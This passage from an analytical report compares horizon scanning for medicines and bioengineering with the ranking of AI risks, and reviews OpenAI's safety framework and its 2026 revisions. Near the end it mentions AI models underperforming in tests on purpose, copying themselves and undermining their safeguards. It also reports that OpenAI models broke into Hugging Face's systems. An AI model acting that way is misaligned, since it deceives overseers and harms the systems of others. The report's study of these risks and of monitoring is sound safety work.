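The largest difference from AI is that medicines pass through registered trials, which give scanners years of notice. The NIHR Innovation Observatory's *Horizon Scanning Methods for Identification of New and Repurposed Medicines* (2025) credits transparent regulation and international rules on registering and reporting trials with supporting this scanning. No comparable international system requires AI companies to register a model years before release and report each stage of testing. NICE can receive a briefing on a medicine two years ahead, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week with the model.

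A trial also specifies which disease the medicine is meant to treat, so NICE knows roughly what question to ask before the results arrive. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use, and users may discover a dangerous one after release. A company that wants to sell an old drug for a new use usually runs new trials and applies for another licence, which gives the scanners another chance to notice, but someone who finds a new use for an AI model doesn't have to apply to anyone.

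Scanning for medical devices may be a better guide for AI than scanning for medicines. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the fringes of MedTech innovation*, conclude that methods for scanning medicines cannot be applied to devices, because devices are developed and regulated differently. *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* proposes a quick search of the literature for weak signals, then a much broader search guided by them. Scanners then remove irrelevant results and treat repeated signals as stronger evidence. This approach suits AI better than a calendar of expected approvals, but it takes more judgement and gives less certain dates.

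The consequences of a late scan also differ. If NICE isn't ready when a medicine gets its licence, patients may have to wait for the treatment, but the regulator has already checked its safety. An AI company can often release a model before outside evaluators have tested it for a particular danger, so if the scan is late, the first evidence of that danger may be actual harm.

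## Scans of biological engineering and the problem of publishing dangers

Biological engineers redesign living things for practical purposes, for example by editing genes or making yeast produce drugs. Much of this work is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help or harm people. Advanced AI is also dual-use, so scans of biological engineering are a good guide to how a panel can look for dangers and how much it can safely publish.

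*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) adapted the procedure of the annual conservation scan. A larger and more international panel repeated the exercise for *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*.

| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, from Britain and the United States | 38, from six continents |
| Issues scored | 70 | 83 |
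| Issues discussed | 34 | 41 |
| Final list | 20 | 20 |
| Relevant within 5 years | 5 | 5 |
| Relevant in 5 to 10 years | 10 | 9 |
| Relevant after 10 years | 5 | 6 |

WHO ran a third scan, *Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns* (2021), which covered only research that people might misuse. According to CSER, an international group looked two decades ahead and chose 15 priorities. Tucker writes in *WHO and artificial intelligence* that 20 to 30 experts take part in the main stages of WHO's foresight exercises.

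As in the conservation scan, both bioengineering panels gave each issue a single score of up to 1,000, but their score covered plausibility as well as novelty and impact. The 2020 organisers considered asking for three separate scores but thought the extra work would bring little benefit. Using a single score saved the participants time, but it means nobody can check later whether they were better at judging impact than plausibility.

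The organisers also controlled how broad an issue could be. A topic such as "regulation of bioengineering" tends to outscore a specific one because it contains many smaller issues. In 2017 they sent participants one example framed at five levels of breadth. These ranged from dual-use research in general, which was too broad, to a single symposium about it, which was too narrow, and participants aimed for the middle. An AI panel would need a similar rule, since "cyberattacks" would probably outscore any particular kind of attack that evaluators could test for.

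The organisers combined the scores using z-scores, which show how far each score lies from that person's own average. If someone gives four issues 900, 300, 200 and 100, the z-scores are about 1.7, −0.2, −0.6 and −0.9, so the first issue keeps its large lead, whereas ranks would put it only one place ahead. This method therefore gives more weight to strong alarm from a few people than the conservation scan, which uses median ranks, but it also gives more weight to one person's enthusiasm for a favourite issue.

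### How far the scorers agreed

Wintle and colleagues measured agreement in the first round with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.150. They also calculated correlations between pairs of participants, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. The median was 0.112 and the highest was 0.463. The analysis covered 210 pairs, which is how many 21 people can form, so it seems to have left out six of the 27 participants.

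Wintle and colleagues call this agreement substantial and highly significant. Chance alone would almost never produce it, but it isn't substantial, because one participant's ranking was almost no help in predicting another's.

The average of all the rankings is much steadier than any single ranking. By a standard formula, the average rankings from two panels of 21 similar people scoring the same issues would correlate at about 0.7. This is a good reason to use a panel instead of one or two experts, although two panels can agree and both be wrong.

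WHO's participants also disagreed widely. They scored issues from 1 to 100, and the scores for one of the final priorities, the lack of a global framework for dual-use research, appear to have ranged from 1 to 99.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* gives no measure of agreement, but it compares the rankings before and after the workshop. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. The organisers take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds, but the figures would look much the same if the second round of scores had been mostly noise. Drawing 20 of the 41 discussed issues at random would have given about ten from outside the original top 20. The scores would also have shifted because only 25 of the 38 participants attended the workshop. Even so, the discussion may well have improved the list.

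### What happened when the time bands ran out

CSER, whose researchers helped run all three scans, tends to ask for numbers only on when an issue might emerge and how urgently it needs research. The time bands are therefore the closest thing to a forecast that these panels published, but they are loosely defined. Wintle and colleagues sorted issues by "relevance", meaning how soon an issue could measurably interact with risks to society, and admit that this is subjective and fuzzy. The 2020 organisers describe their bands both as when an issue will be most relevant and as when it is likely to be realised, two times that can be many years apart.

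Four issues show how hard the bands are to check. The bands for the first, second and fourth have expired, and the band for the third is about to expire.

| Issue | Scan and band | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | 2017, within 5 years | He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018 |
| New approaches to gene drives | 2017, within 5 years | Nobody had released a gene drive into the wild by the end of 2022 |
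| Vaccines and drugs made in plants | 2017, 5 to 10 years | Canada authorised a plant-made Covid-19 vaccine in 2022, but the maker's owner closed the company in 2023 |
| Designing proteins for a chosen function | 2020, within 5 years | The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised computational protein design |

Genome editing and protein design were good choices. In 2020 the panel highlighted machine learning that predicts a protein's structure, and the AI system AlphaFold made a major advance in this later that year.

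A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a population faster than normal inheritance allows, and could be used, for example, to suppress mosquitoes that carry malaria. The issue was in the earliest band, but its entry also predicted that gene drives would probably stay in laboratories and small contained trials until society accepted them, so it is hard to see what could have proved the entry wrong.

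The 2017 panel saw a shift towards using plants for industrial production. Its example was the vaccine maker Medicago, which had produced ten million doses of influenza vaccine within a month in an American military challenge. The panel was right that the technology could produce an approved vaccine, but so far it has been too optimistic about the industry.

Some issues in the most distant band arrived much sooner than expected. In 2017 the panel put adaptable technologies for fighting new pandemics more than ten years away. By May 2020, developers were already testing Covid-19 vaccines based on platforms built for other diseases, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. The panel had reserved the last band largely for issues that affect society indirectly, through platforms, markets or infrastructure, which confused how an issue would affect society with when it would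 do so. The 2020 panel also put pig organs for human patients more than ten years away, but surgeons transplanted a modified pig heart into a living man in January 2022. Such operations remain experimental.

These examples are too few and too deliberately chosen to give a success rate. But within three years, an evaluator who had postponed work on everything in the last band would have been unprepared for the pandemic platforms.

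### Mirror life as a test of timing

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. Mirror life would consist of cells built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They thought such bacteria were probably at least a decade away and argued that nobody should make them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. The magazine *Wired* had published an article about the possible dangers of mirror cells in 2010, but this was the first large public warning by specialists.

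Mirror life is not on the final list of either bioengineering scan. The 2017 panel gave xenobiology, the attempt to build life with an unfamiliar chemistry, as an example of an issue it left out for being too improbable, difficult or distant. Mirror life fits that description. Yet the panel did recognise a similar danger in a technology that was closer to working. It listed microbes with a rewritten genetic code, and worried that they might resist viruses and grow unchecked in nature.

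Wintle and colleagues excluded distant issues from their scan, but they acknowledge that their reasons for doing so can also make such issues good subjects for a horizon scan, and they suggest a separate process for them. In 2020 the organisers tried something simpler and secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates by proposing more speculative issues. Four of the nine issues these two proposed (44 per cent) reached the final list, compared with 24 per cent of all the issues scored. But the ones that reached the shortlist were hardly more novel than average, since about 68 per cent of participants had heard of them, against 70 per cent for all issues.

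The conservation panel chose its 2026 list in September 2025, nine months after the warning in *Science*. Sutherland and colleagues highlighted the unknown effects of mirror biomolecules, a subject that includes individual molecules as well as whole cells. Specialists had already given this warning, but repeating it was still useful if most conservationists had not heard it.

The 2026 listing of mirror cells came after the specialists' warning but probably before the danger. A listing in 2017 would have given researchers seven more years to reconsider, and some of the scientists who signed the warning had been working towards mirror cells. The scoring method probably prevented an earlier listing, because when plausibility, novelty and impact are combined into one score, an unlikely catastrophe can easily rank below a moderately important issue that is almost certain to happen.

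### When a list of dangers is itself dangerous

An information hazard is a harm that can follow from publishing true information. Horizon scans are unusually exposed to this problem because they look for harmful possibilities that are plausible, have a large impact and are not yet widely known, which is close to what an attacker would want. The better a panel is at finding unfamiliar dangers, the more useful its list could be to an attacker. A ranking would also show which ideas experts take most seriously.

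Secrecy also has a serious drawback, because the people who could prevent the harm may never hear about the danger. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) estimates that there are millions of life scientists and says that only a small percentage know about and can manage safety, security and dual-use problems. The case for publishing is strongest when the danger comes from well-meaning researchers, as with mirror life, because a warning may be enough to stop them. It is weaker when the main danger is deliberate misuse and only a few officials can do anything about it.

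General categories are usually safer to publish than details. In 2004, the US National Research Council published a list of seven types of experiment that deserve review before they begin, and WHO repeats the list in its guidance. Researchers need such a list to recognise when their work needs caution.

The simplest way for a panel to handle a dangerous issue is to leave it out. Sutherland and colleagues replaced one issue on the 2026 longlist because it raised ethical concerns, which they do not describe. Wintle and colleagues omitted extreme risks from small malicious groups, but said they did so because bioengineers already knew about them. If a danger is missing from a published list, an outsider often can't tell whether the panel overlooked it, dismissed it or withheld it. An auditor might then record a miss for a panel that had identified the danger.

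Panels can also describe a danger vaguely. The 2020 entry on malicious uses of neurochemistry suggests that governments might use drugs to make people more submissive, and explains how this could weaken the ban on chemical weapons, but it names no new substance or method. This is probably enough detail for a diplomat, but a scientist developing a defence would need much more. The vagueness would also make it difficult to decide later whether the warning had come true.

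Both bioengineering panels left their final 20 issues unranked because the scores were too close, not because a ranking would be dangerous. The 2020 organisers published every participant's anonymous score sheet. Publishing the scores lets other researchers check the calculations and carries little risk for an issue such as drought-tolerant crops, but it would be much harder to defend for a list of possible weapons.

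A third option is to put the sensitive details in a restricted annex, but neither bioengineering scan mentions one. WHO has not published a record of how the experts in its foresight exercises discarded issues. Whatever the reason, the effect on outside scrutiny is similar. Tucker argues that WHO uses these exercises to support its existing priorities for AI in health, and that seeing what was removed would be a valuable check. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether the experts rejected other views or never raised them.

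A restricted annex at least preserves the evidence, so an auditor could compare it with later events and publish only the totals, as researchers did with drug companies' confidential forecasts. Everyone else would have to trust the auditor, and the panel would have to decide who else could read the annex.

Scientific journals already have some procedures for deciding whether to publish dangerous information. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, a report on a meeting of publishers and editors in September 2025, describes declarations by authors, expert review and referral of worrying papers to someone more senior. A horizon-scanning panel could put its draft list through similar checks before publishing it. But the meeting's participants reported that definitions of dual-use research differ, so one journal might print an entry that another would hold back.

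## Expert rankings of AI risks

Experts have also ranked AI risks directly, without first searching for signals. The largest such exercise was a Delphi study in which 272 people judged how severe 24 kinds of AI risk could become by 2030. The organisers did not ask the panel how much anyone could do about each risk, so the results alone don't show which risks to test first.

### A 2020 ranking of AI crimes

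University College London organised a much smaller exercise in February 2019. Over two days, 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government considered crimes that AI might enable in the next 15 years. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) describes how small groups rated each crime on its harm to victims, its profit to criminals, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat. Profit included achieving any criminal aim, such as spreading terror. For each quality, the groups sorted the crimes on a grid with one space at each end and four in the middle, so they couldn't rate every crime as serious.

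The organisers averaged the ratings and put the four qualities on a common scale. They added achievability to difficulty of defeat to estimate how likely a crime was to succeed, and harm to profit to estimate its impact. The lower of the two totals became the crime's score. A crime with totals of 3 for likelihood and 0 for impact therefore ranks below one with 1 for each, even though the first crime's totals add up to more. This sensibly keeps easy but trivial crimes away from the top.

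The final list had 18 crimes. Some of the rankings have aged better than others:

| Crime | Ranking in 2020 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Fake audio and video of real people | Highest | The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with fake colleagues |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Robotaxis carry passengers in several American cities, but terrorists have continued to drive vehicles themselves, as in New Orleans in 2025 |
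| Cyberattacks that use machine learning | Medium | In 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations |
| Forged art and music | Lowest | An AI-generated band, the Velvet Sundown, attracted hundreds of thousands of Spotify listeners in 2025 before the people behind it admitted how they made the music |

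The delegates chose well in ranking fake audio and video first. Forgery came last partly because a convincing fake painting has to be a physical object. That is still a fair point about paintings, but it never applied to music. The delegates thought AI cyberattacks would be harmful and profitable but were less sure that criminals could carry them out. The 15-year period runs until 2034, so the high ranking of driverless vehicles may yet prove justified.

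The delegates ranked AI-assisted stalking low because each case harms one person and they thought it would be hard to do on a large scale. Similar reasoning may explain why fake sexual images of real people did not get their own category. Cheap apps have since made such images easy to produce, so a crime that harms one person at a time can still become a very large problem.

Recent news probably influenced the delegates too. During the workshop, newspapers reported that OpenAI had held back a text generator because it might be too dangerous. Caldwell and colleagues cite the story to support rating AI-written fake news highly achievable. This could be recall bias, but the story was also good evidence, since convincing machine-written text became cheap to produce within a few years.

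In the ranking, a crime scores higher if it is hard to defeat. Caldwell and colleagues reverse this criterion when they consider where to spend money, suggesting starting with crimes that are very harmful and relatively easy to defeat.

### From 1,725 risks to 24

The 24 risks in the Delphi study came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications. Its compilers had sorted most of them into 24 kinds, grouped under seven headings such as misinformation, malicious use and system failures. The panel did not propose risks of its own, so the study resembles the scoring stage of a horizon scan without the search that comes before it.

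The compilers put each catalogued risk in the one category that fit it best, but the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues explain that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause harm through misuse, accident or an AI system acting against its designers' goals. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fit either category.

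### The panel and its three rounds

The organisers recruited experts from 37 countries by direct invitation, referrals from colleagues, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. The remaining 109 or so participants presumably came through the form and the networks, for which there is no response rate. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

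Among participants who gave their details, 79 per cent were from Europe or North America and 45 per cent worked at universities. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies, whose staff are the most likely to have seen unreleased models. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis.

The first round took place in September 2025, and two more followed in October and November. In the later rounds, the organisers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but may have discouraged people from reconsidering them. They also used AI to summarise the experts' comments, with the originals available underneath.

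Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. While 163 people claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency, only 34 did in environmental harm. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts.

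The organisers kept the second description short because they worried that naming a level of spending would anchor people on a figure when even specialists might not know what it meant in practice. They accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies. The comparison between the scenarios is therefore hard to interpret, since one expert might have taken a pragmatic measure to be a voluntary audit and another a licensing law.

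### The leading results

To calculate a severity score, the organisers numbered the levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and averaged them, weighting each level by the points experts gave it. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives the five levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points out of 100. The score is (1×20 + 2×30 + 3×30 + 4×15 + 5×5) / 100 = 2.55.

These five risks had the highest scores under business as usual. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

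| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9–26.4] | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0–21.6] | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1–27.5] | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1–24.8] | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9–18.1] | 5–10% |

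The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 remained at 5 per cent or more.

The order of the top five risks means very little, because their severity scores span only 0.05 points on a five-point scale and a 17 or 18 per cent chance of catastrophe falls inside all five intervals. The intervals measure only how much the averages might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not whether the whole field is too worried or too relaxed.

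The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable groups, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. An evaluator could use these ratings to decide who should receive a test result.

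The organisers applied a consensus rule to these ratings, but not to the severity scores. Experts reached consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent matched it exactly. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50 per cent.) They did so on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of that difference comes from the scale, because a median at the top score requires at least half the panel to have given that score, whereas a middling median can result from widely scattered answers.

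### What the severity score hides

Risks with very different expected losses can have the same severity score. Suppose risk A is certain to cause substantial harm, while risk B is equally likely to cause negligible or catastrophic harm. Both score 3. On the panel's financial scale, substantial harm means a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and catastrophic harm starts at $100 billion. The expected loss is therefore at most $100 million for A and at least $50 billion for B, a difference of at least 500 times.

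Environmental harm is not among the five most severe risks in the published ranking, but according to the trade publication PPC Land the panel gave it a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. False information is in the top five, with a lower chance of 12.8 per cent. Someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophes would rank environmental harm above false information, though the environmental figure comes from no more than 34 people.

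The definition of catastrophe varies too. The panel's table covered ten kinds of harm, and a risk could reach the top level by causing more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, global democratic collapse or a worldwide loss of privacy, among other outcomes. Equating a million deaths with $100 billion implies a value of $100,000 per death, whereas American government agencies usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. By the agencies' measure, the threshold for financial losses is roughly a hundredth of the threshold for deaths. It is also less than 0.1 per cent of what the world produces in a year.

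Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They adapted the best scale they could find and tested it on six experts, who thought aloud while using it. The pilot led them to raise the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. This left losses between the two amounts without a level. They argue that some imprecision is unavoidable when one scale has to cover 24 risks, and propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one.

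That reply is reasonable for a first attempt, but it weakens the headline result. The 10 per cent figures don't separate the probability of mass death from that of expensive accidents. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the figures express belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. Yet they argue that many risk frameworks would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable, a comparison that needs more precise figures than the study can provide.

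### Adding up the catastrophes

One way to test the figures is to combine them. If each of the 24 risks had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under mitigation, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent.

Even that figure is low if the risks are independent, because the panel put five of them above 10 per cent. Using 12 per cent for three of the risks, 11 per cent for two and 5 per cent for the rest gives a probability of about 80 per cent that at least one occurs. Under business as usual, with 18 risks at 10 per cent and six at 5 per cent, the probability is 89 per cent.

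Saeri and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that the panel thought a catastrophe likely, because nobody asked the panel for a joint probability and catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. If a single disaster would count under several headings, as a biological attack might, adding the probabilities counts it more than once. In the extreme case where the less likely catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one, the chance of at least one would equal the largest single figure, 12 per cent with mitigations or 21.5 per cent without.

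The panel's answers therefore put the chance of at least one AI catastrophe under mitigation anywhere from 12 per cent to near certainty, a range too wide to be useful. One extra question about that overall chance would have narrowed the range and let experts notice if their separate answers added up to something they did not believe.

Even 12 per cent is high compared with some other estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent, though probably under a stricter definition. Saeri and colleagues say their figures agree with forecasting platforms within an order of magnitude, but by that standard a 20 per cent estimate would agree with one of 2 per cent.

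### Top concerns and severity disagree

The organisers also asked the experts which of the 24 risks concerned them most over the same five years, allowing up to three choices. For this question, experts could choose risks outside their own field.

| Risk | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
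| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Three of these also have top-five severity scores, but competitive dynamics and false information do not. Overreliance on AI, which covers people becoming emotionally dependent on AI systems or trusting them in a medical emergency, ranked eighth among top concerns but only 20th for severity.

If each expert had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5 per cent of them on average. Even the leading concern was picked only about twice as often as that. According to the supplement, all 272 experts answered, but the percentages fit 213 people, which is close to the number who completed every round. If 213 people answered, the third-placed risk received just one more vote than the fourth.

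Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks outside their expertise because those risks seemed especially vivid, or because they cared about harms the severity scale did not fully capture. The second explanation seems likely for overreliance, because none of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers mental health. An expert who worried about millions of lonely people depending on chatbots would have had trouble recording that concern. Overreliance may therefore have received a low severity score mainly because of this gap in the scale.

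Experts also struggled to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems because the scale covered harm to people and institutions. Saeri and colleagues therefore left these results out of their main charts. They caution that a low score does not mean the panel considered the subject unimportant.

### Who chose to answer

People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the invitation. Letting experts rate only the risks they know adds a second bias, since people often choose a field because they think its dangers are serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and cite research showing that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They chose specialists anyway because they thought generalists would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

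Exaggeration by specialists would make the probabilities too high, but it would distort the ranking only if some groups exaggerated more than others. That is possible because each risk had a different group of raters, and some fields may attract more pessimistic people. Environmental harm could look worse than discrimination only because more pessimistic people rated it. The organisers have made their data public, so other researchers could check this by comparing two risks using only the people who rated both.

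The conservation scan avoids this problem by having every participant score every issue. That would be exhausting with 24 risks, two scenarios and dozens of ratings of groups and sectors, but the organisers could have had everyone rate the same few risks and used those answers to adjust for each person's general level of alarm.

### The question nobody asked

The Delphi study contains no question about tractability, which is how much progress extra effort would bring. Saeri and colleagues say that they ranked perceived danger and did not compare the costs and benefits of addressing each risk. They suggest another Delphi study to assess which countermeasures would work.

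The difference between the two scenarios is hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues warn that a larger reduction in percentage points could mean that a risk is easier to reduce, that work on it has already started, or that its estimated chance was higher to begin with. Using proportions helps with the last of these. Mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but cut the figure for environmental harm by only about 30 per cent. That comparison still does not show whether competitive dynamics are easier to reduce or whether more work on them has already started.

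Popular accounts of the study have blurred the distinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's public summary, describes several experts' comments as views on tractability. MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* presents the severity ranking to business readers as a ranking of urgency. A milder risk may be more urgent than a severe one if the chance to act on it is about to disappear and work on the severe risk can wait without making things worse.

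An earlier survey did ask about tractability. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that spending an extra $10 million on the area over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

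The organisers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. The number of raters is in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
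| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Controlling access to models and securing their interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

A survey that asked only about importance would have ranked access control and tests for deception equally, but they differ clearly in tractability. A small grant would probably achieve more outside access control, though funders could still support access control through the larger, longer programmes that O'Brien and colleagues recommend for such areas.

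The design of O'Brien and colleagues' survey is more useful than its ranking. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to sixth place. Respondents chose which fields to rate, and the organisers had mainly invited people who had published in those fields. These researchers have an obvious reason to agree that another $10 million would bring progress. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias because the answers were anonymous, and they describe the results as directional.

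The two surveys also define serious harm very differently. O'Brien and colleagues treat 100 deaths as comparable to $10 billion. That is $100 million per death, a thousand times the rate implied by the Delphi scale. A risk that mainly threatens lives could therefore look far more important in one survey than in the other, even if the experts agreed on what would happen.

### What a severity ranking can say about the next test

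Weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities rank high on both severity and concern in the Delphi results, so evaluators have good reason to take them seriously. But "dangerous capabilities" includes deception, persuasion, hacking, weapons development and a model's ability to copy itself, so evaluators cannot tell from a single rating which one to test first. Testing a model would also reveal little about competition between companies or the concentration of power, which need other kinds of study.

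The value of a test depends on how much it would reduce a risk as well as on how severe the risk is. Suppose experts give risk A a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and risk B a 6 per cent chance. The company will keep its strongest safeguards against A whatever another test shows, so testing for A again would prevent nothing. A test for B would detect the danger half the time, and the company's response would then prevent half of the catastrophes in those cases. This would cut the chance of a catastrophe from B from 6 to 4.5 per cent, so B should be tested first even though A is more than three times as likely to cause one.

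Severity limits how much a test could be worth, because no test for B can prevent more than the 6 per cent. An evaluator could therefore use a severity ranking to drop risks that would not justify even a perfect test. To order the rest, the evaluator would have to ask experts who know the tests and the company how likely each test is to find the danger, and what the company would do about it.

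## How AI companies and regulators choose which risks to test

AI companies mostly decide which risks to test by following their own safety frameworks. These are published policies that name the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

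### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually clear about how a danger gets onto the list. OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category", which it measures before each major release, only if the risk meets all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm |
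| Measurable | Evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it |

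Three risk categories met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

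OpenAI also has a second tier of risks, which it calls "Research Categories". These include models carrying out long tasks alone, deliberately underperforming in tests, copying themselves, or undermining the safeguards placed on them. OpenAI promises to study these risks and develop tests for them, but it does not commit to measuring them before each release.

Unlike WHO's weighted sum, these conditions allow no trade-offs, so a danger that fails one of them stays off the tracked list however bad it is. If reviewers have an 80 per cent chance of judging each condition correctly, and their errors are independent, they will list a danger that meets all five only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). Requiring all five conditions keeps the list short, but it makes misses more likely than false alarms.

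In its 2025 revision, OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the second tier, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It dropped persuasion altogether, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risk did not fit its criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described this change as OpenAI no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

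OpenAI put persuasion back on its list of risks because of European and Californian law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for those laws, covers "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations and election interference. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But OpenAI does not regularly test for manipulation. The company calls its work on this risk exploratory, sets no capability levels for it and prefers to monitor use after release.

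### The 2026 rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

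The Astra case shows that listing a risk can lead a company to act on a result. Because OpenAI had defined the danger and the threshold in advance, it paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and kept many other Astra tasks on hold until they met stricter security rules.

OpenAI built its old framework mainly around releases. It now also requires monitoring during training and evaluation whenever a model as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. When OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* at the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

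OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the paper, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Before staff can use a model outside an isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and how easily people can monitor it.

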